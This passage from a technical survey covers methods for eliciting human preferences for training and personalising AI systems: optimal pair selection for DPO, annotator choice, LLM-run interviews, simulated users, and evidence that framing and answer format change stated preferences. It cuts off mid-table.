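π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z.

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two of them. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry model with the remaining expression, then adjusts the language model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

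To predict how well the trained model will do, Han and colleagues use two matrices. The first, Σ, is the average of ggᵀ over the chosen pairs, where g describes how the predicted difference in reward shifts when the model's parameters change. For linear features, g is just τz. The second matrix, I, measures how much the model's response probabilities shift. For linear features, it is the covariance of the features among the responses that the model would write to the same prompt. The best set of comparisons minimises

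trace(I × Σ⁻¹),

which adds up the error in each direction, weighted by how much that error matters.

For example, suppose accuracy has a variance of 9 among the model's responses and warmth a variance of 1. Each available pair differs in only one of them, by the same amount. If a share q of the labels goes to pairs that differ in accuracy, the trace is proportional to 9/q + 1/(1 − q). D-optimal design splits the labels evenly, which makes this expression 20. Its minimum is 16, reached when three quarters of the labels go to accuracy.

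Han and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons n, the DPO model's shortfall from the best possible model is very likely to be at most

(C/n) × trace(I × Σ⁻¹),

where C doesn't depend on n or on which pairs the developer chose. They also prove that no way of training on the same labels can have an average shortfall below τ/(2n) times the average trace, taken over the parameters that might be the true ones. The constants may be far apart, but both bounds depend on the trace and n in the same way. Halving the trace is therefore worth about as much as doubling the number of labels.

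Like the methods that Liu and colleagues criticise, Σ leaves out p(1 − p). Han and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, so the omission affects only the constants in their proof. In practice, it could still waste labels on pairs with an obvious winner.

Both matrices depend on the parameters of the best model, which the developer doesn't know. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead, and prove that this works nearly as well if the two models are close. In practice, the developer:

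1. generates a pool of responses and records the starting model's internal representation of the last token of each
2. fits a linear approximation to the starting model's probabilities, and uses it to estimate I
3. finds the weighting of the pairs that minimises the trace
4. draws n pairs, with higher-weighted pairs more likely to be drawn, and sends them to annotators.

None of these steps needs a label, so all the comparisons can go out in one batch.

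### Spending labels on close calls

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim instead to predict the preferred response in every pair in the pool. If the estimated difference in reward is 5, give or take 2, the developer already knows which response wins. If it is 0.5, give or take 1, the winner is unclear, even though the estimate is more precise. D-optimal design does not account for how far an estimate is from zero.

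Zhao and Jun measure the difficulty of a pool by

ρ* = min over λ of [ max over z of ( V(z, λ) / (w·z)² ) ],

where λ is the share of labels given to each pair and V is the variance, per label, of the estimated difference in reward. Close pairs have a small w·z, so they need more precise estimates. The main term in the number of labels that their algorithm needs is proportional to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that any method with the same guarantee needs a number of labels proportional to ρ*. The gap between the two results depends on the largest difference in reward. It is a factor of about 3 if no difference exceeds 3, and about 50 if the limit is 6. The algorithm also needs a warm-up phase that grows with the square of the number of features, which would be expensive with thousands of features.

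Their simpler rule subtracts each pair's estimated difference from its margin of error and picks the pair with the highest result. The first pair above scores 2 − 5 = −3 and the second 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the rule picks the second. In one of their examples, each pair tests a separate feature, and the difference in reward is 1 for every pair except the last. With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1 for the last one, reducing uncertainty equally across all pairs takes on the order of 10,000 labels, compared with 200 for the simpler rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

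About half of those 200 labels go to a pair whose responses are almost equally good. Ranking that pair wrongly would make little difference to users, so Han and colleagues' criterion seems better for training a model. Zhao and Jun's criterion suits a developer who needs correct rankings.

### Choosing who answers

Annotators differ in how reliably they pick the better response, and the same person may judge legal answers well and music recommendations badly. Liu and colleagues give each annotator a separate accuracy, β, for each topic. As in the Boltzmann-noisy model, β multiplies the difference in reward, so the comparison contributes

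β² × p(1 − p) × zzᵀ.

They prove that the most accurate annotator is not always the most informative. The table shows why, with information in multiples of zzᵀ.

| Annotator's β | Information when one response is better by 1 | Information when the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 6.25 |

The annotator with a β of 5 is by far the best person to ask when the responses have different strengths that balance out, but when one response is clearly better, she makes too few mistakes to reveal the size of the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the combination of pair and annotator that increases the determinant most. They suggest that people outside the legal field could give useful judgments of legal answers, but the formula supports this only for pairs with a fairly obvious winner, and only if people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry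 model.

The model also treats disagreement as inaccuracy. Someone who consistently prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones will get a low β, so the method will tend to consult her less. That is a serious problem if the developer wants a model that serves people with different preferences.

### Tournaments

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) borrows the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar scores in each round. Its version starts with random pairs, updates every response's score, and then chooses the pairs with the highest p(1 − p). For two options, this quantity is half the volume-removal score, which can favour identical options. That tendency does little harm here because each response has its own score, and learning that two scores are equal is useful.

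In 100 simulations with 100 items each, the tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons. Random pairs scored with the Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, which the researchers call a reduction of about 86%. Much of that advantage probably comes from how the methods turned answers into scores, because better pairing can't explain all of it. With the simulated spread of quality, a random pair gives at least two thirds as much information as an evenly matched one, so choosing even matches should reduce the number of labels by no more than about a third. One difference in scoring is that the simulated judges could declare ties, which the basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow.

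A tournament also has to pause after each round to collect answers, and it scores only the responses entered in it. The researchers acknowledge that developers would still need to train a reward model on the results.

### Tests with simulated judgments

Han and colleagues first tested their method on simulated labels that fitted their assumptions, with 12 features and 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. The trained model's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than with Dope, an earlier method based on D-optimal design, and 58% to 61% smaller than with ActiveDPO, though they restricted ActiveDPO to a single batch. In other simulations, choosing the starting model's most likely responses worked badly, so a developer shouldn't discard unusual responses before selecting pairs.

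They then trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using the IMDb dataset and measuring reward with a sentiment classifier. In one test, they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In another, they used 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs from eight responses to each. They repeated the first test 30 times and the second 80 times. In both tests, their selection method produced more positive reviews for a given distance from the starting model than taking the first prompts or the first two responses. The method evidently helped even without enough labels for the proof to apply. GPT-2-large represents each response with 1,280 numbers, so 175 comparisons can't measure every direction.

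Liu and colleagues simulated 20 annotators and five features. With 1,000 labels, the average distance between the estimated and true weights was 1.25 when they chose both pairs and annotators, 1.48 when they chose only pairs, 2.16 when they chose only annotators, and 3.30 with random choices. This ordering supports choosing both, but all four averages were worse than the 1.12 they would have got by setting every weight to zero.

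Zhao and Jun's simulations show how a method can focus too much on pairs that are close to a tie. The simulations included 40 hard pairs that all differed from one another along a single direction. A method that always chose the pair closest to a tie kept returning to these 40 and yielded little information about anything else. It did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

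### Tests with human labels

The same rankings don't all hold with human judgments. Liu and colleagues used PRISM, in which people had scored the responses of several language models. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, grouped the annotators into 14 clusters, and selected 5,000 labels to train each reward model. Each reward model then picked a response to each prompt, and the researchers looked up the score people had given it:

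| What the method chose | Average human score, batches of 50 | Average human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Joint selection beat random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points, small but statistically significant differences. Selecting only pairs did worse than random selection, although it had provided most of the benefit in the simulation. This may be because the method fills each batch with the pairs that score highest individually, which may be near-duplicates. The Bradley-Terry model with fixed features may also describe real people less well than simulated ones.

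Zhao and Jun tested their simpler rule on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset of human comparisons, choosing pairs in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained with their rule predicted held-out human preferences better than those trained with any of the five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early but improved little afterward, whereas the method that always chose the closest pair started slowly and caught up. Reward models trained with Zhao and Jun's rule also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, but other reward models scored those responses, and some of the differences could have been due to chance.

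Han and colleagues used the same dataset to train Pythia-2.8B. From 160,800 human comparisons, they selected 80,400 in one test and 96,480 in another. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers to 500 test prompts with the answers people had preferred in the dataset. Models trained on their selections won more often than the benchmark at both sample sizes and at all three levels of randomness they tried when generating answers.

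The benchmark was the first 80,400 or 96,480 comparisons in the pool, which may not be representative if the dataset groups similar conversations together. A random sample would have been a fairer test. Selecting half the pool is also very different from the situation that motivates the method, in which the developer can afford to label only a small fraction.

### When random selection is nearly as good

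*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the model writes new responses as it trains. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and labels from AI systems rather than people. Active selection barely changed how often the trained model's responses beat the original's, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that a model with a strong pretrained base needs little steering, and that its responses are already varied enough for a random sample to be informative.

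Their results are weaker evidence against the other methods in this section. They tested only one selection rule, which picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing such pairs provides little information unless the prediction is wrong.

The rule did sometimes prevent failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, with a safety-specific reward model as the judge, random selection lowered its score on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average change was 0.1 points. Stronger models showed much smaller differences.

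Random selection should do well when most pairs in the pool differ in the features that matter, or when the developer can label a large share of them. It does badly when the important pairs are rare. If only 2% of pairs differ in whether a response contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 500 will include about ten. Generating more varied responses or selecting pairs deliberately would help in that case. As in an adaptive interview, the developer should also label some random pairs to test the result.

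### When the features change during training

The calculations above assume that the features stay fixed while the developer learns the weights. Zhao and Jun freeze the language model and train only a final layer on top of it, partly because updating the whole network can distort its features. Developers usually update the network too. Two responses that had nearly identical features in the starting model may then come to have different ones, and a pair chosen to measure one trade-off may measure another.

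Liu and colleagues suggest replacing z with the slope of the predicted reward difference with respect to all the network's parameters. The information formula stays the same, but it is accurate only near the current parameters. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the full matrix would have about 8 billion billion entries, so developers would have to approximate it. In a later survey, Liu and colleagues say that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are.

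Han and colleagues' experiment with Pythia gives some reason for optimism. They computed the features once from the starting model, compressed them to 128 numbers per response, then trained the entire network. Their selection method still beat the benchmark, although their proof covers neither the compression nor the linear approximation.

A developer can reduce the problem by collecting labels in a few batches and recomputing the features after each one. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses a similar schedule for reinforcement learning in general, updating only occasionally so that people can answer many comparisons in parallel. For a language model, each extra batch requires another round of training and another wait for annotators. Extra batches are probably worthwhile if the first one changes the model substantially, because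 the starting model's features are then a poor guide to which comparisons the developer still needs.

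## Letting a language model ask the questions

The travel assistant asks only about what its designer thought to include, such as prices and arrival times, so it could fail to find out that its user has to catch the last train home. An open question, such as "What matters to you about this trip?", lets her mention the train herself. A language model can interpret her answer and decide what to ask next.

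Open answers can also contain conditions and reasons. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people when it would be ethical to steal a loaf of bread. One person would accept stealing it to feed a family but not to get back at the company that made the bread. In another task, someone said they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked political articles. A yes or no answer would have left out both qualifications. Reasons help predict new choices. A person who enjoys tennis articles may follow the professional game or may want a better serve, and a recommender can use that reason to predict whether they would want an article about grip.

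Nobody has a choice rule for a paragraph of free text, so the designer has to rely on the language model's interpretation of it. The text may also add little. In the heart transplant study, people's written explanations didn't help language models predict better than a linear utility function.

### Generative active task elicitation

Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation. A language model writes each question itself, taking the earlier answers into account. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask whatever would be most informative. They tried three kinds of question:

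- **Invented examples:** would you read this article about fusion cuisine?
- **Yes-or-no questions:** do you enjoy reading about health and wellness?
- **Open questions:** what do you do in your free time, and why?

The study had 388 participants and three tasks: recommending articles, judging when stealing bread is ethical, and deciding which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions. Others had up to five minutes to write a description of their preferences, and in the article task some labelled real articles instead. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements from what each person had written.

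For each case, GPT-4 gave a probability that the person would say yes. If it gave 0.8, it scored 0.8 when she said yes and 0.2 when she said no. At each minute, Li and colleagues measured how far the average score had risen above its level before any questions, and they took the area under the resulting curve. The area is larger when the score rises early. Over five minutes, a method that gains 0.10 in the first minute and then stops improving has an area of 0.45, while one that gains the same amount steadily throughout has an area of 0.25.

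By this measure, GPT-4's questions did better than people's own descriptions in 7 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three tasks, though the difference on moral judgements could have been due to chance. For articles, the questions also did better than labelling, and open questions did particularly well. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Most groups had only 20 to 30 people, so the study is better evidence that the approach works than that any one kind of question is best.

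People left preferences out of their written descriptions and didn't notice until they saw concrete cases. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". In the article task, people rated how well their descriptions covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterward.

### Adding a Bayesian model

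A language model told to ask an informative question doesn't calculate how informative the question will be. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) split the work between GPT-4 and a Bayesian model. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether a news article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The Bayesian model then holds a range of possible weights for each feature, wider for those ranked higher.

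Each query compares two options, each with two of the ten features, which allows 990 pairs. The Bayesian model picks the pair with the highest information gain. GPT-4 then turns the pair into an ordinary question and invents an article to illustrate each option. The answer updates the weights through the Bradley-Terry model.

About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes, then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. The full combination predicted these choices best. Predictions were worse when GPT-4 chose the comparisons, when GPT-4 made the predictions from the same answers, and when people had to interpret the raw lists of features without GPT-4's wording.

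When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked much better than comparisons. But Handa and colleagues' system doesn't ask open questions, because its Bayesian model can't process the answers. The system also can't learn the weight of any feature missing from GPT-4's list of ten. Having GPT-4 write the list instead of a designer is probably an improvement, but the list can still omit features that matter.

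Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, avoid a fixed list by having the language model write whole hypotheses, such as a paragraph describing someone's taste in films. The system works in a loop:

1. The language model writes a varied set of hypotheses about the person.
2. It checks each one against every earlier answer, and the system discards those that don't fit.
3. It proposes several multiple-choice questions.
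4. For each question, it estimates how a person matching each hypothesis would answer.
5. The system calculates the information gain from these estimates and asks the best question.

Step 2 deals with premature conclusions. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers and became too confident too soon. Both problems got worse as the conversation went on.

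They measured the effect of each step with the game 20 Questions, where the right answer is known. When the target was a celebrity, GPT-4o found it 45% of the time if it simply asked questions, and 63% if it reasoned in writing before each one. The full system succeeded 86% of the time. Without the check against earlier answers, success fell to 52%. Success fell to 50% when GPT-4o chose among the same candidate questions using its own judgement, so it could evidently write good questions but was poor at recognising them.

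To learn film preferences, the system asked 200 simulated users five questions each, then recommended ten films. The recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in the game. A version that chose the question with the least predictable answer did no better than plain prompting. That rule could select a question about a film fan's favourite ice cream, because the answer is hard to predict, even though it reveals nothing about their taste in films.

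### One exchange with the travel assistant

Suppose the travel assistant's user is flying home from a conference. The assistant asks what would make her choose one flight over another, instead of starting with a price. She says she would pay to arrive earlier if she had a meeting that day, but on the way home she doesn't much mind when she lands, as long as it's in time for the last train.

Her answer splits v, the value of an hour, into one value for meeting days and another for trips home. It also adds a feature that the designer had left out. The language model has to turn her words into probabilities. It might turn "doesn't much mind" into a 90% chance that an hour is worth less than $32 to her on the way home, and leave the value for meeting days spread evenly between $0 and $64. "As long as" could be a firm rule, or she might take a taxi if the flight were $60 cheaper, so the model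 gives each reading a 50% chance.

The language model proposes four follow-up questions, and the Bayesian model scores them, assuming as before that she answers wrongly 10% of the time:

| Follow-up question | Chance of a yes | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| On a meeting day, would you pay $32 more to arrive an hour earlier? | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| On the way home, would you pay $32 more to arrive an hour earlier? | 18% | 0.21 bits |
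| Would you land after the last train if the flight cost $60 less? | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Do you like window seats? | 50% | 0 bits |

The first and third questions tie, but only the third could change today's booking. She answers yes to the third, and the probability that she would accept the late flight for $60 rises from 50% to 90%. If the assistant had recorded "must land before the last train" as a rule, it would have hidden a flight she was willing to take.

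The weakest step is translating "doesn't much mind" into 90%. That figure comes from the language model's general idea of what people mean, and she may mean something else. The assistant should treat it as a starting point that later choices can overturn.

### What models learn from the answers

Choosing good questions helps little if the assistant ignores the answers. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn from a user's choices, using a task much like the travel assistant's. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the simulated user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The researchers then measured how often the model picked the right flight from new sets of three, where guessing would be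 right a third of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 45% | 58% |
| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on a Bayesian model's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian model itself | 58% | 81% |

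Llama 3 70B did best of the eight untrained models, and most of the others barely improved after the first round. Training Gemma to imitate the Bayesian model's guesses, including the wrong ones, worked better than training it on the right answers. The guesses show what a sensible assistant would recommend on limited evidence, before anyone could have inferred the preferences that determine the right answers. The skill also carried over to hotels and to shopping for real products.

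Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian model's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. The second model's internal activity contained more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected, so an assistant can have information about what someone wants and fail to use it.

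These models are small or a few years old, and newer ones may do better without special training. More hidden preferences should still make the job harder. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests assistants that can ask one question per turn to discover one to three preferences. As the number of preferences rose, the assistants generally took more turns and succeeded less often, even though the simulated users always answered truthfully.

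### When the assistant relies on a stereotype

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people, who stated their preferences about flights and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. The untrained models did surprisingly well after one choice but didn't improve with more. The researchers attribute this to people's predictable tastes, such as liking cheaper flights. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the same shortcut, in which a model assumes everyone wants the cheapest option.

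Average accuracy hides the problem because the stereotype is accurate for most people. A traveller who would pay more for a shorter flight keeps getting the cheapest one, whatever she chooses. Designers should therefore measure how much predictions improve between the first answer and the last, as Li and colleagues' score does, and check accuracy separately for people with unusual preferences.

Language models can also rely on their own assumptions during an interview. One participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that the chatbot missed much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Another said it kept asking the same question, and the transcripts supported both complaints.

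### Interviews with thousands of people

Anthropic uses its language model, Claude, to run research interviews. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three stages. First, Claude drafts questions from the research goals, and researchers edit them. Claude then interviews each participant for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, researchers analyse the transcripts with Claude's help, and another AI tool counts how often each theme appears.

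In the first test, 97% of 1,250 professionals felt that the interview had captured their thoughts well. This is an encouraging sign about the experience of being interviewed, but the email task shows how easily people can overlook something that matters to them.

A much larger study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, later drew on interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Claude asked everyone the same main questions, including what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand". Many people first mentioned productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. Claude eventually classified 11% of participants as mainly wanting free time and 19% as wanting to do better work. If participants had chosen from a fixed list that included "be more productive", both groups could have picked that option.

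But the follow-up question may have led some people to that answer. Someone asked what productivity is for will probably name something other than work, even if she just enjoys being good at her job. One of Li and colleagues' sample questions has a similar fault. It asks why a person's hobbies "captivate" them before they have said that any do. Anthropic could measure the effect by asking only a random half of participants the follow-up and comparing what both groups later use AI for.

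Anthropic acknowledges two other sources of bias. The participants were active Claude users, who already found AI useful, and the interview asked about hopes before concerns. Li and colleagues did check whether talking to GPT-4 changed people's judgements of the test cases and found no effect, but their conversations lasted only five minutes.

### Stated preferences and later choices

Qiu and colleagues' human participants were much harder to predict than the simulated users, mainly because their choices didn't always match the preferences they had just stated. The exact Bayesian model had been ahead on the simulated users, but the language models trained to imitate it did better with people. Like a cutting method, the Bayesian model could go badly wrong after a single inconsistent choice. The language models had learned a rougher version of its rule, which happened to tolerate such choices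 better.

Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted people's choices of articles poorly. The weights learned from comparisons predicted them better. People may know that they care about both science and politics without knowing how much of one they would give up for the other.

Anthropic's first study found a similar gap between what people said about their work and what Claude conversations showed. In interviews, 65% of professionals said AI mainly helped them with tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In an earlier analysis of Claude conversations, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. The gap doesn't prove that anyone misreported, because the two studies covered different people and users may rework Claude's output after the conversation ends.

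When people's words and choices conflict, their choices aren't always the better guide to what they want. Someone who says she wants to read less celebrity news, then clicks on it, may be describing how she would like to behave. An assistant could point out the conflict and ask which she wants it to follow. *From Weights to Words* (2026) studies a way of doing this in which a system describes in plain language the preferences it has inferred, and people correct the description. About 450 people took part in the study on moral dilemmas and another 450 in the one on films. The main test was whether the corrected model better predicted held-out choices, which is a stricter test than whether people liked the description.

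### Simulated users

Many tests of these methods use language models to play the part of people. In Choudhury and colleagues' film test, a language model with a written profile answered the questions and then rated the recommended films. This test is open to two problems that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes. Simulated users may behave differently from people, and automatic ratings may not match people's own experience.

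Simulated users tend to be too cooperative. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users disclosed more about themselves than real users did, wrote more readable messages and were more easily satisfied, which can make chatbots look better than they are. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users included polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Neither study was about preference elicitation, where extra disclosure matters even more. A real traveller may not think of the last train until she sees a flight that lands at midnight, but a simulated one may mention it without prompting.

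Better simulators reduce the gap between simulated and real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that their overall behaviour was still far from that of real users. Combining simulators with different weaknesses brought the behaviour closer. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that a model trained on real users' messages was generally more realistic.

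Results from simulated users can still apply to real people. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested a method for personalising food and image choices with 960 people and found improvements, as it had with simulated users. Half the participants played an assigned character, but the rest used their own preferences. Li and colleagues found that simulated users ranked elicitation methods in roughly the same order as people did for articles and emails, but not for moral judgements. A designer can therefore use simulated users to discard methods that fail even under easy conditions, but should test the rest on people, especially when the questions are about values.

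## Wording, order and setting: testing whether an answer reflects a preference

People often have no settled preference to report, and form one while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed decades of evidence for this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). The methods described so far instead treat an answer as a noisy report of a utility function that the person already has.

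Slovic compares measuring a preference with weighing. We find the same object heavier whether we put two objects on a pan balance together or weigh each one separately. A preference that existed before the question should also stay the same when the wording of the options or the form of the answer changes. But the preferences people express in complex or unfamiliar choices, such as those between gambles, jobs or surgical treatments, often change with the wording or the form of the answer.

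### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one, for points that they could exchange for money:

- Safer bet: a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100
- Riskier bet: an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150

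The two bets have almost identical average payoffs, at 386 and 385 points. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safer bet all three times they asked. When they asked three times for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he wanted 400 points for the safer one each time, and 500, 650 and then 550 for the riskier one.

Only the form of the answer had changed. An analyst would conclude from his choices that he valued the safer bet more, but from his final prices that he valued the riskier bet more, by 150 points. Repeating either question would only have made the analyst more confident in the conclusion drawn from it, because his answers to each question gave the same ranking every time.

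Such reversals were common. In a larger experiment with imaginary payoffs, 73% of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Across all pairs, 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the safer bet with a higher price for the riskier one, and only 3.1% showed the opposite mismatch. Careless mistakes can't explain the reversals, because the two mismatches would have been equally common under the error model that came closest to fitting the data.

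The students who played for real points priced their bets under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, which makes an honest price the best answer. Even so, 11 of the 14 reversed at least once. The interviewer then pointed out the inconsistency to them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how someone could exploit them. For example, the student above would pay 550 points for the riskier bet, swap it for the safer one and sell that for 400, leaving the student with no bet and 150 fewer points. The other two refused to change their answers.

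Lichtenstein and Slovic think preferences reverse because people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to allow for the chance of losing. People who choose between bets have no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more to them. Later evidence supports this account. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant meals, which don't translate directly into a price. Economists who doubted the original results tried stronger incentives and clearer instructions, but the reversals persisted. Two groups of researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people may have learned to be consistent in those markets, rather than having had a consistent preference all along.

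The form of the answer matters outside gambling too. In a study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose between options. If the travel assistant's user thinks time matters more than money, her choices between flights will probably imply a higher value for an hour than the price she would name herself.

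### The same outcome in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In the second group, 78% chose the gamble.

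An analyst using the standard gamble would draw opposite conclusions from the two groups. If saving nobody has a utility of 0 and saving all 600 has a utility of 1, the first majority's choice implies that saving 200 has a utility above 1/3, and the second's implies that it is below 1/3. Depending on the wording, the analyst would report that the public either avoids risk or seeks it when lives are at stake.

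Outcome questions for AI systems have the same weakness. In the heart transplant study, a waitlist survival rate of 90% could also be described as a death rate of 10%. Showing each version to half the participants would test whether the wording affects the weight they give to survival.

### Together or one at a time

Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another one, but anyone can recognise a torn cover. An analyst who looked only at the separate prices would conclude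 that buyers care more about the cover than the contents.

Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two dinner sets judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw the two sets side by side, they preferred the larger one.

Someone who rates a single chatbot response can judge its tone, but may not notice that it leaves out an important fact until she sees another response that includes it. But comparing responses can also draw attention to differences that an ordinary user, who sees only one, would never notice. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments don't settle which way of judging is reliable. Comparisons seem better for judging qualities that matter whether or not the reader notices them, such as accuracy, while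 separate ratings may be better for judging how pleasant a response is to read.

### Speech, order, speed and instructions

Hearing a response instead of reading it can also change people's preferences. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 pairs of chatbot responses from PRISM. One group read them, and another heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. About nine people in each group rated each response from 1 to 100. The two groups gave the higher average rating to the same response in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what chance would produce.

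Even two groups of readers would disagree about some close pairs, so the difference between reading and listening can't explain every mismatch. But the effect of the medium varied significantly from prompt to prompt, favouring different responses in different cases. Readers and listeners also seemed to use different standards. Extra length raised readers' ratings about 40% more than listeners'. When explaining their choices, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", while readers more often used "detail".

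When listeners preferred one response, their ratings of the two also differed by less, an average of 28 points compared with 42 for readers. A developer who treated every gap under 30 points as a tie would therefore discard many more of the listeners' preferences than of the readers'. The two groups were made up of different people, but an earlier study, *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), had the same annotators judge both text and speech and also found that preferences differed.

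Everyone in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment saw or heard the two responses one after the other, and both groups tended to rate the second one slightly higher. Randomising the order cancels this bias on average but leaves it in each person's answer. A designer can estimate it by adding a number, κ, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(second over first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(second) − u(first) + κ))).

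If people choose the second of two equally good responses 60% of the time, κ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Researchers can estimate κ if they randomize the order, because this separates the effect of coming second from the quality of the response.

Raters worked faster as the session went on, but their average ratings didn't drift, so quick answers aren't necessarily careless. But in a smaller follow-up, some raters barely distinguished between responses. When Broukhim and colleagues removed the faster half of that group, the rest needed about the same gap to declare a winner as listeners in the main study. Raters set their own pace in both studies, so we can't tell much from these results about the effect of a deadline.

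Researchers can also use instructions to change answers deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that varied the information people saw, the training they received and the question they answered. The experiment that varied the information was meant to show that researchers could move people's stated preferences closer to what a chosen model of their choices predicts. This makes the data easier to learn from, but a good fit then does not show that the model describes how people would choose without the intervention.

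### Four kinds of answer

A designer who finds an inconsistency still has to work out its cause. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of answer, using examples from PRISM, where some people rated the same response more than once.

| Kind of answer | What it means | Response that one person rated | Scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
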